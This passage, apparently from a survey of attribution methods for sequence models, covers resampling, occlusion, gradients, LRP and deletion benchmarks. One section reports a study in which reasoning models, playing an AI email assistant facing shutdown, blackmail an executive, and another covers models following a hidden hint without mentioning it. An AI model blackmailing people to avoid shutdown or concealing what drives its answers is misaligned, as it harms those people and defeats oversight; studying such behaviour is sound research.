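If nearly every replacement produced by resampling repeats the original idea, few useful continuations remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that fewer than about ten can give unreliable estimates. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Their average solution had about 4,200 tokens, so drawing 100 continuations at every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens for one solution.

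### When the model restates what was removed

Even when a replacement sentence differs from the original, the model can still express the original idea a few sentences later. The answer then stays the same even if it depends on that idea. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resample again whenever the idea returns. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts needed to keep it out, and measure its importance using only continuations in which it never reappears.

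One study tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. For each model, the study used 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four resampling attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, an importance of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about 3 percentage points. Sentences about what to do were more important.

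The result for plans follows partly from the method, because a model kept from writing anything resembling a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to blackmail him. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, although Macar and colleagues caution that a motive could affect the model without appearing in its text.

They also compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones. Both kinds expressed ideas that might discourage blackmail, such as doubt or ethical concerns, but the model had generated the resampled sentences at that point in its reasoning. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while some resampled ones eliminated it. 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text around the insertion, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. An idea can therefore seem unimportant because the handwritten sentence expressing it doesn't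 fit the surrounding reasoning, which is another form of the off-distribution problem.

Information from the prompt can also remain in the reasoning after the analyst removes it from the prompt. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so scoring one sentence at a time could give every sentence a small score even when the whole chain had a large effect.

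## Comparisons where the right answer is known

For most trained models, nobody knows for certain which inputs the model used, so when two methods disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Some researchers therefore design the task or the network so that they know in advance which inputs should score highly. Occlusion and gradient methods have both failed such tests, usually for different reasons.

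### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained very small LSTMs to do arithmetic. Each step of a sequence supplies a pair of values, one of which is zero. At two random steps, $a$ and later $b$, the nonzero numbers $n_a$ and $n_b$ are in the first position. At every other step, the nonzero number is in the second. The network must compute $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$ and ignore the other numbers. The right scores for addition are therefore $n_a$ at step $a$, $n_b$ at step $b$ and 0 elsewhere. For subtraction, the score at step $b$ should be $-n_b$.

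For each task they trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, on sequences of 4 to 10 steps. On test sequences of 13 or 14 steps, the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. The table shows the share of the total absolute score that went to the two relevant steps. If every step had the same score, that share would be about 15%.

| Method | Addition, share on the two steps | Subtraction, share on the two steps | Subtraction, correlation with $n_a$ | Subtraction, correlation with $n_b$ |
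|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| Gradient × input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| LRP with the gate rule | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| LRP with products split equally | 54.1% | 42.3% | 0.08 | −0.29 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −0.26 | −0.50 |

On addition, occlusion and gradient × input both recover the numbers almost perfectly. Subtraction is harder because the network has to remember whether a number has already arrived, and it uses its gates for this. Contextual decomposition also fails on subtraction, and Arras and colleagues suggest that saturated gates make its approximations inaccurate.

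They attribute occlusion's failure to off-distribution inputs. Every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, so removing one probably disrupts the network. This can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion assigned about three quarters of the score to irrelevant steps, and blanking one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. Blanking any step also produces the pair (0, 0), which never occurred in training. In the addition task the numbers were both positive and negative, so zero lies between values that occurred in training. In the subtraction task they were all between 0.5 and 1, and the gates may leave the state unchanged only when the second position holds a positive number. Replacing each irrelevant number with another from the same range would test this.

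The task also suits gradient × input, because the correct output is linear in the two relevant numbers. Arras and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. In their word-deletion experiment on film reviews, gradient × input did worse than occlusion.

### LSTMs built by hand

A trained LSTM can solve a task in an unexpected way, so Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights by hand. In the main task, the network reads a string of the letters a, b, c and d and decides whether it contains one of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but not necessarily side by side. The string aacb contains ab because each a comes before the b. Hao therefore expects both a's and the b to receive scores, and the c to receive none.

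Hao built two networks for this task, and both classify every string correctly. The counter network keeps seven counters in its cell state. Four count how often each letter has occurred. The other three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a listed pair, and each has a gate that blocks it until a letter that can start such a pair has appeared. For aacb, the gate for b's opens because the count of a's is above zero, so the b adds 1 to its pair counter and the output is "true".

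The automaton network has one hidden unit for every combination of a state, such as "an a has occurred", and a latest letter. Exactly one unit is on after each step. The forget gate clears the cell state at each step, and the previous hidden state controls which unit the next letter can switch on.

| Method | Letters highlighted in aacb, counter network | Letters highlighted in aacb, automaton network |
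|---|---|---|
| Expected | a, a, b | a, a, b |
| Occlusion | b | second a, c, b |
| Gradient × input | b | b |
| LRP with the gate rule | b | b |
| Integrated gradients | a, a, b | no clear pattern |
| Saliency | mainly later letters | b |

On the counter network, occlusion, gradient × input and LRP all miss the a's, each for a different reason. Occlusion misses them because either one is enough to complete the pair. Gradient × input misses them because two a's hold the gate fully open, so a slight change to one of them has no effect. LRP misses them because they affect the pair counter only through a gate, and it assigns no relevance to gates.

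Integrated gradients succeeds because it raises all the letters from zero together. At about 40% strength, the count of a's becomes large enough to open the gate, and the output jumps. The a's cause this jump, and the b causes the rise that follows. With Hao's weights, the exact integral gives about 0.13 for each a, 0 for the c and 0.27 for the b.

On the automaton network, occlusion highlights the c because blanking a letter resets the automaton. A zero vector writes nothing to the hidden state, so every hidden unit becomes 0. This is also the hidden state at the start of a string, so blanking a letter erases everything before it. The occlusion score is nonzero exactly when the network would classify the letters after the blank differently from the whole string. In aacb, blanking the first a leaves acb, which still qualifies, so the score is 0. Blanking the second a leaves cb and blanking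 the c leaves b. Neither qualifies, so both scores are nonzero.

The baseline causes this error, not the removal itself. If the analyst deletes the c and closes the gap, the network reads aab and still answers "true". Deletion would give a score only to the b, the same incomplete answer that occlusion gives for the counter network.

### Counting letters and matching brackets

Hao's other two networks show how much the attribution scores depend on saturation. One classifies strings by whether they have more a's than b's, using a single counter that goes up for each a and down for each b. Occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients all give positive scores to a's and negative scores to b's, as expected. Occlusion's scores for a's and b's differ slightly in size because the output is the tanh of the count. In aaabb, removing an a lowers the output by 0.43, and removing a b raises it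 by 0.30.

Saliency scores every letter 0 on this task because Hao's version adds up the signed derivatives for each letter, and the positive derivative for "a" cancels the negative one for "b". LRP fails when the count returns to zero partway through a string. In aabbb, this happens after four letters, so the old count contributes nothing to the final one, and LRP passes nothing back to the first four letters, leaving them blank. Hao checked this by opening the gates slightly less. With gates at 0.999, the counter no longer reached exactly zero, the network still classified every test string correctly, and 22% of the strings had a blank section. With gates a little closer to 1, over 90% did.

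The last network reads brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. After "[([]", for example, the answer is ")". The network stores the unclosed brackets and uses large powers of 2 so that the latest one decides the answer. These large values saturate its units so strongly that all three gradient-based methods give every bracket a score of 0. LRP is the only method that consistently finds the matching bracket, and occlusion finds it only sometimes.

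The zeros from integrated gradients probably result from how Hao computed the integral. For a string with an unclosed bracket, the output differs from its value at the baseline, so the exact scores can't all be zero. The output changes very close to the start of the path, and a calculation that uses a limited number of points can easily miss that change.

### Deleting letters from the strings

Hao also measured how quickly each method finds the important letters. He took 100 random strings that contained a listed pair and repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter from each, recomputing the scores after each deletion, until no listed pair remained. Every shortened string is a valid input for this task, so the test avoids the problem of unnatural text. The table gives the average share of the string deleted, and lower is better.

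| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP with the gate rule | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients comes close to the optimum on the counter network but does no better than chance on the automaton network. Gradient × input and LRP fail on the automaton network because they score only the last letter. Deleting letters according to these scores therefore removes the string from the end, and a pair near the beginning remains until almost every letter is gone.

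Occlusion does well on the automaton network even though its scores for aacb look wrong. It scores the c as high as the second a, but it also identifies letters whose removal would break up a pair, and that is enough to choose a good order for deleting letters. An analyst who judged the methods from a few heatmaps could easily have rejected occlusion, even though it was the best of them.

### When two networks compute the same function

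The counter and automaton networks give the same answer for every string, yet most methods score their inputs differently. Hao counts this against the methods, because the expected scores come from the task, which is the same for both networks. But the automaton network depends on the c in a way the counter network doesn't. After it reads the c in aacb, its only record of the a's is the hidden unit that the c switched on. If a blank replaces the c, the network loses that record. Occlusion's score for the c therefore accurately reflects how this network responds to a blank, even though it doesn't match the score expected from the task.

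The difference between the two networks matters if such inputs can occur in use, as with the forecasting models that differed only on unrealistic readings. If the network will only read strings of these four letters, the analyst can compare only real strings, on which the two networks always agree. If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, Shapley values based on deleting letters are 1/6 for each a, 0 for the c and 2/3 for the b in both networks. These scores match what Hao expected for both, though Hao did not test any method that averages over coalitions.

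Gradient methods are supposed to meet a related condition, implementation invariance, which requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Two networks compute the same function only if they give the same output for every possible input vector, including vectors that represent no letter, such as half the vector for "a". The two networks here agree on letters but not on these intermediate vectors, so gradient methods can score them differently without violating the condition.

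Hao argues that the rule also gives little protection in practice. A setting $u$ controls how strongly each letter changes the counters. Networks with $u$ at 8, 16 and 64 are almost identical, with counter steps that differ by less than 0.001, but integrated gradients produced visibly different heatmaps for the string accb. The weights are set so that each letter affects the network only through its product with $u$, so a larger $u$ squeezes the same curve into a shorter part of the path and leaves the exact integral almost unchanged. The heatmaps probably differed because the numerical integration used too few points for the steeper curves, which would be a less serious problem.

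### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Hand-built networks are probably more saturated than most trained ones, so a method that fails on them may still work in ordinary use. Poerner and colleagues tested trained networks on text using two tasks that indicate which words should matter.

They preferred these tasks to human judgements because people and models can rely on different evidence. In a collection of newsgroup posts, for example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics, but a human annotator did not mark it as relevant.

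The hybrid document test uses classifiers trained on Yelp reviews and on newsgroup posts from 20 topics. Sentences from the test documents are shuffled, joined in groups of ten, and classified. If the classifier labels a hybrid document "electronics", the word that an attribution method scores highest should come from a post about electronics. The method gets a point when it does.

In the agreement task, a model predicts whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence will be singular or plural. The verb after "the link provided by the editor above" must agree with "link", although "editor" is closer. A method scores a point if it ranks the subject highest. The table gives the percentage of points scored for the main architectures. For the agreement task, it counts only correct predictions.

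| Method | Reviews, LSTM | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Agreement, GRU | Agreement, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one word | 74 | 78 | 60 | 82 | 91 | 86 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 93 | 78 | 74 | 84 | 64 | 63 |
| Gradient × input | 81 | 79 | 59 | 89 | 81 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 81 | 60 | 89 | 90 | 78 |
| LRP with the gate rule | 91 | 82 | 79 | 89 | 90 | 86 |
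| DeepLIFT | 94 | 82 | 78 | 89 | 91 | 85 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 85 | 83 | 89 | 62 | 67 |
| Random word | 70 | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 27 |

The GRU is the gated recurrent network from earlier sections. LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' version of LIME, fitted to 3,000 random extracts of one to six words.

The best size for a perturbation depends on the task. Widening the occluded window from one word to seven raised the LSTM's result from 74 to 93 on reviews, where several words often express the same opinion and can replace one another. It lowered the result from 86 to 63 on agreement, where one word determines the answer and a wide window spreads that word's effect over its neighbours. LIMSSE did best or nearly best on hybrid documents but failed on agreement, because an extract of six words often doesn't contain both the subject and the verb. For the GRU, it identified the subject less often than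 a baseline that always chose the word just before the verb, which was right 66% of the time.

Gradient × input did well on the convolutional network and worst on the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the convolutional network's ReLU units, which are linear for positive inputs, make the gradient accurate. They expected integrated gradients to help with the LSTM's saturated units, but on newsgroups it raised the result only from 59 to 60. The 50 points they used along the integration path may have been too few. LRP and DeepLIFT, both with gates treated as fixed weights, were the most consistent methods across tasks and architectures.

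The right answers in these tests are only approximate. A positive review can contain a critical sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is good evidence for a plural verb even though it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute percentages literally, but they consider the comparison between methods valid. That is reasonable for large differences, such as the 20 points between LRP and gradient × input on newsgroups. Small differences are less reliable, because a method could lose points for correctly finding words like "few".

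### Verb agreement in Transformers

The networks that Poerner and colleagues studied are now old. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) repeated the agreement test on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They used 29,000 examples from real text and applied the attribution methods to the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

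| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| LRP, attention weights held fixed | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP is a form of LRP that also passes relevance through the attention weights. ALTI-Logit divides the logit among the outputs of the network's layers and traces the attention layers' share back to the input tokens.

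Gradient × input did well on the LSTMs that subtract numbers, but it was no better than chance on GPT-2 and only somewhat better on Llama 3. Passing relevance through the attention weights, rather than holding them fixed, helped on BERT and Llama 3 but hurt slightly on GPT-2, so neither choice was best on all three models. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differed, given that their components are similar. They did not test occlusion or integrated gradients, so the study doesn't show how perturbation compares on these models.

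The study also shows that the answers a benchmark treats as correct can easily be wrong. An earlier version of the test treated the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank was about 0.60 with that version and 0.81 with the correct subjects, where 1 means that a subject token always ranks first.

### Synthetic time series

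A time series can have dozens of measurements at each step, whereas text has one word at each position. An explanation of a time series prediction must therefore identify both the right time and the right measurement. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested time and measurement identification separately in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*.

"Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions" (Ismail et al., 2020) uses series with 50 features and 50 time steps, generated from seven kinds of random process. Most designs add a constant to a chosen block of values in one class and subtract it in the other. The block can be large or small, fixed or moving, and can cover a few time steps or a few features. In other designs, the position of the block determines the class. The paper reports results for LSTMs, LSTMs with input-cell attention,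 convolutional networks and Transformers, but only for models with accuracy above 95%. The attribution methods include several gradient-based methods, three forms of perturbation and sampled Shapley values.

To test a method, they selected the highest-scoring cells that together made up a given percentage of the total score. They replaced these cells with new values from the process that generated the background, so the perturbed series still resembled the training data. They also calculated a weighted precision, the share of the selected cells' total score that falls inside the block. If three selected cells have scores of 5, 3 and 2, and only the first and last are in the block, the precision is 70%.

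No method was consistently best, and perturbation methods had no general advantage over gradient methods, even though both were applied to networks that solved the task. For the LSTMs, replacing the highest-scoring cells lowered accuracy about as fast as replacing cells at random, whichever method produced the scores.

Evaluating time steps and features separately showed that the methods were much better at finding the informative time steps than the informative features. Here, a time step counts as informative if any of its features is in the block, and a feature counts as informative if it is in the block at any step. A method that gave one feature a high score at some step tended to give high scores to nearly all the features at that step.

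Ismail and colleagues don't establish the cause. For gradients in a recurrent network, the chain rule may explain part of it. The derivatives for all the features at step $t$ share the factor $\partial S / \partial h_t$, so when the output is sensitive to $h_t$, all the features at that step can get higher scores. This doesn't explain why occlusion had the same problem.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, combines perturbation with an existing attribution method. It masks one whole time step and adds up how much all the attribution scores change. For steps where the change is large, it then masks one feature at a time and measures the change again. The final score of a cell is the product of the two results. On convolutional networks, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve for raw gradients from 0.33 to 0.40 with a fixed block and from 0.23 to 0.34 with a moving block.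 It requires up to 2,550 gradient calculations for a series of this size, instead of one.

The benchmark shows which cells are informative, but not which of them a network uses. In the designs with large blocks, more than 35% of the cells are informative, and a network could reach high accuracy using a fraction of them. A method that correctly found only the cells the network used would then have low recall. Replacing those cells might not lower accuracy, because the network could still classify the series from the rest of the block. The designs with small blocks, where fewer than 10% of the cells are informative, reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) later used the same ten designs to test a new way of training networks, and found that Transformers gave the worst results.

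### Planting the evidence

Researchers can learn what a trained network uses by adding known evidence to its training data and checking that the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey recommend a procedure of this kind, developed by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The researchers insert words that give away the label, train the classifier, verify that it uses those words, and then see whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. The hybrid documents and synthetic series lack the verification step. This step tests how the output responds to a changed input, so the procedure uses a perturbation to establish the right answer.

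*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies a similar idea inside a language model. It scores features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. The study tested whether attribution could identify the features changed by a known edit, using 100 pairs of texts. SHAP reached an AUROC of 0.79 for insertions, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.52 for removals, where integrated gradients did no better. The right answers are imperfect here too, because the output moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the removals. The results also concern internal features and may not carry over to scores for words.

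Researchers could now repeat Hao's comparison on Transformers without setting each weight by hand, because a compiler can turn programs written in RASP, a small programming language, into Transformer weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections they could use, of 121 and 86 programs. Compiled Transformers use hard attention, in which a position either attends to another or ignores it, so gradient methods would probably encounter the same saturation as in the bracket network. The Transformers in the second collection are trained to behave more like ordinary ones, so they would provide a fairer test.

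## Deletion tests, stability and cost

Researchers only know the right scores when they have designed the task or the network. To judge scores for an ordinary trained model, they mostly use a deletion test, which has four steps:

1. Score every input in a sequence.
2. Remove the highest-scoring input, by deleting it or replacing it with a baseline.
3. Run the model on the altered sequence and record its output or its accuracy.
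4. Continue down the ranking, average over many sequences, and compare the results with removals in random order.

If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring inputs first should lower the output faster than removing inputs at random. Some tests also start with the lowest-scoring inputs, whose removal should leave the output unchanged or raise it.

### Why the test favours occlusion

Occlusion and deletion tests both remove inputs and run the model again. If a deletion test removes one input, uses the same replacement as occlusion and measures the same output, the drop it measures is the occlusion score, so no other ranking can beat occlusion's on that test.

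Occlusion can lose this advantage when the test removes several inputs. In the clipped three-event model, every event has an occlusion score of 0, so the ranking is arbitrary and may start with event 2, which never affects the output. Shapley values rank events 1 and 3 first, and removing both brings the output to 0.

Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They deleted up to three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, joining up the words that remained. They computed each word's relevance to the correct grade once, on the original sentence. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the most relevant words first and measured how far accuracy fell. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the least relevant words first and measured how far accuracy rose.

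The results are on a scale where random removal is 0 and occlusion based on probabilities is 100. This form of occlusion is the upper reference point because its attribution scores come from almost the same operation as the test.

| Method | Most relevant words first | Least relevant words first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, raw class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP with the gate rule | 97 | 49 |
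| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

LRP's 97 is more impressive than occlusion's 100 because LRP never removes a word. The standard deviations in that column were as high as 16, so the test can't rank the top four methods. Gradient × input was clearly worse than those four.

In the last column, the choice of output matters more than the choice between perturbation and propagation. Both forms of occlusion remove the same words, but measuring the raw class score instead of the probability halves the result. A misclassified sentence becomes correct when the correct grade's score exceeds all the others, and the raw score for one grade doesn't reflect the scores of the rest. LRP also explains the raw score and does as well as occlusion measured on that score. The squared gradient does worse than chance because it is never negative,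 so it gives its lowest scores to words with little influence instead of words that count against the correct grade.

### Retraining after removal

Accuracy can also fall because the altered input misleads the model. In an extreme case, Subramanian and colleagues replaced the half of the pixels that gradient × input ranked highest in images of handwritten 0s and 1s, and their classifier's accuracy fell to 22%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Replacing a random half left accuracy at 99.8%. The altered images must have contained evidence for the wrong digit, since missing information alone would only reduce accuracy to chance. The ranking used the derivative of the training loss, which depends on the correct label, so it favoured pixels whose replacement would push the network towards the other digit.

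The replacement value can also decide which method wins, as when Kakati and Puhan's lead over MambaLRP nearly vanished with blurred pixels.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaces the top fraction with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network learns to treat the replacement colour as uninformative. If its accuracy is still high, the removed pixels contained little information that the remaining ones lack.

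When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Retraining on images altered this way raised accuracy to 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

Under ROAR, raw gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, although both had seemed to work without retraining. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image didn't help either, but squaring the gradients before averaging, or taking their variance, gave rankings far better than chance. Hooker and colleagues tested no occlusion or other perturbation scores, probably because ROAR needs a score for every pixel of every training image. Even without them, they created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

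A more basic limitation of ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the scores. Suppose a review reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." and the original model relies only on "great". A correct attribution ranks "great" first, but a new model trained without that word can learn to use "liked" and remain accurate. ROAR would then rate the correct ranking poorly.

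*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by rescoring the words after each round of removals. The method masks the top 10% of the words, retrains the model, rescores the remaining words with the retrained model, and masks the next 10%. Once "great" is gone, the new scores should put "liked" near the top. On medical records used to detect diabetes, raw gradients beat random removal only with this recursive version.

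Madsen and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, using an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa, a Transformer. No method was consistently best, and the ranking depended on both the model and the task. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile. They consider the deletion test infeasible for SHAP and difficult for large language models.

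Retraining also gives the new model information that the original never had. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For instance, if an attribution method usually removes the end of negative reviews and the middle of positive ones, a retrained classifier could predict the label from the positions of the gaps.

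The shape of the removed region also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from photographs of birds. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they chose the pixels at random and 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. Neither choice used information about the network. Scattered removals leave neighbouring pixels that show nearly the same thing, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

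A method can therefore improve its result by producing blurrier maps. Song and colleagues smoothed the maps from several gradient methods and two controls. Smoothing can't add information about the network, yet a Gaussian filter improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version of the test. These experiments used only images, but a time series with slowly changing readings would probably show the same bias, since removing one reading leaves similar values on either side, while removing a long stretch doesn't.

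Training a model on masked inputs beforehand avoids retraining it at every step. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a model this way, then masks words in rounds, recomputing the scores each time and checking that the masked text still resembles the training data. It uses the same model for the explanation and the test. The paper also argues that occlusion scores are valid only for models trained this way, which would rule out occlusion for most models already in use.

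### Effects that cancel out

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) objects to removing many inputs at once. If one reading raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a method that correctly ranks these two first gets no credit. A method that picks two readings that each raise the risk by 0.05 appears better, because removing them changes the prediction by 0.1.

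Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the inputs one at a time in order of absolute score and adds up the changes:

$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \right\rVert_1,$$

where $F$ is the list of class probabilities and $x_k$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked values. The two large effects now add up instead of cancelling. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-ranked values first, and there a small total is better.

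Jang and colleagues showed how much cancellation matters by ranking the same integrated gradients scores in two ways, for a single-layer gated recurrent network that predicts deaths in intensive care. Removing the top 10% of values by absolute score left 97.4% of predictions unchanged. Removing the top 10% by signed score, which ranks values supporting the prediction first, left 85.5% unchanged, better than ExtremalMask's 93.0%. A method therefore does better on the usual test if it leaves out evidence against the prediction.

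The table compares the two kinds of test on the same data, with zeros as the replacement. Lower accuracy and higher CPD are better.

| Method | Accuracy, top 20% removed together | CPD, 50 values |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.991 | 0.016 |
| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.975 | 0.120 |
| LIME | 0.988 | 0.071 |
| Dynamask | 0.974 | 0.052 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.932 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.974 | 0.342 |
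| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

TIMING, their own method, changes the path of integrated gradients by keeping random segments of the series at their real values and scaling only the rest up from zero. It then averages over many choices of segments. It falls between occlusion, which scales one value at a time, and integrated gradients, which scales them all. Unlike integrated gradients, its scores don't add up to the difference in output. TIMING's lead over integrated gradients is small here, with standard errors of 0.021 on both figures, but on boiler data its CPD was twice as high.

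Occlusion's very low CPD is puzzling. If occlusion and the CPD test both replace values with zeros, occlusion should identify the value whose removal changes the prediction most, at least for the first removal. Jang and colleagues describe occlusion as using either zeros or random noise, so a mismatch between the two replacements may explain part of the result. The gap nearly disappears on synthetic data. In one simulation, CPD was 0.191 for occlusion, 0.196 for integrated gradients and 0.208 for TIMING. In another, LIME scored 0.163, slightly above DeepLIFT's 0.162.

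CPD has its own bias, because it gives higher scores to removal orders that make the output swing up and down. In the unclipped three-event model, Shapley values and integrated gradients both rank the events 1, 3, 2 by absolute score. Removing them in that order takes the output from 2 to 1 to 0, where it stays, for a total change of 2. Removing event 2 first, then 1, then 3, takes it from 2 to 3 to 1 to 0, for a total of 4. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating between positive and negative values can inflate the measure, and ask users not to choose the order by sign. The example shows that ordering by absolute score can have a similar effect by accident.

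A higher CPD also didn't mean better recovery of the inputs that generated the labels. In the first simulation, ExtremalMask had a lower CPD than TIMING (0.174) but found far more of the relevant inputs, with an area under the recall curve of 0.745 compared with 0.434. Either the network ignored some relevant inputs, or CPD misses something that comparison with the known relevant inputs detects.

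### Scores that change from one moment to the next

Users may also distrust scores that change when little else has changed. Some variation comes from sampling. TimeSHAP's scores, for example, varied between repeated runs by about as much as their average size. Scores can also vary because the prediction being explained is slightly different.

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* examined this second kind of variation with 14 attribution methods. The model was a small Transformer-type network that predicts, every five minutes, whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. A week of data has 2,016 time steps and 231 features, or 465,696 feature-time pairs. For each of two patients, the study compared the attribution maps for two consecutive predictions during a circulatory failure.

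The maps from gradient, SHAP and occlusion methods changed substantially within five minutes, although the patient's condition presumably hadn't. Gradient and SHAP methods gave the highest scores to the current time step and almost nothing to earlier ones, so they didn't show what had led up to the failure. Removing or shuffling one feature-time pair at a time was infeasible, according to the study, and the resulting maps resembled random noise. To occlude a larger window, the analyst has to choose its length, but nobody knows how long a warning sign lasts.

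An attribution map can change suddenly and still be correct. If the network relies mostly on the latest reading, the highest score moves forward by one step with each prediction, and two correct maps will differ at almost every position. Comparing scores for readings of the same age, instead of the same clock time, would show whether the network's behaviour had changed.

Some occlusion and permutation maps also gave nonzero scores to readings taken after the prediction. The network can't use those readings, so replacing them can't change the output, and their scores should be exactly zero. The error suggests that the software combined several predictions or measured the wrong one.

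The study proposes learned masks such as Dynamask and ExtremalMask instead, but supports them only with a visual comparison for two patients, with no deletion test. Jang and colleagues tested both masks on different patients and a different network. Both had a lower CPD than integrated gradients, which gives less reason for confidence in the masks.

### Passes through the model

The computation required often determines which method an analyst can use. The table gives the number of passes through the model for a sequence of $T$ inputs, including the original run.

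| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Needs the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, LRP | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, $k$ points | $k$ | $k$ | Yes |
| Single removals | $T + 1$ | 0 | No |
| $m$ sampled coalitions | $m + 1$ | 0 | No |
| Mask search, $s$ steps | about $s$ | about $s$ | Yes |

Besides access to the internals, LRP needs a rule for every type of layer.

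Each pass through a recurrent network takes $T$ steps for a sequence of $T$ inputs, so Arras and colleagues count about $2T$ steps for a gradient or LRP and $T^2$ for occlusion. For a twenty-word sentence, that is 40 and 400 steps. Occlusion can still be faster than integrated gradients, which with 50 points takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while occlusion takes 21 forward passes for the same sentence. If forward and backward passes take equally long, occlusion is faster for sequences of up to 98 inputs.

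An analyst can also avoid about half of the work of single removals. In a network that reads in one direction, replacing input $j$ can't affect the states before step $j$. The analyst saves every state during the original run, loads $h_{j-1}$, and runs only the steps from $j$ to $T$. The total number of steps for all the removals is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} (T - j + 1) = \frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

compared with $T^2$ without reuse. For 20 inputs this is 210 steps instead of 400, and for 100 inputs it is 5,050 instead of 10,000. The scores are identical. This is the recurrent counterpart of the saving that Liu and colleagues get in a Transformer. An LSTM needs both its hidden state and its cell state, and a network with several layers needs the states of every layer.

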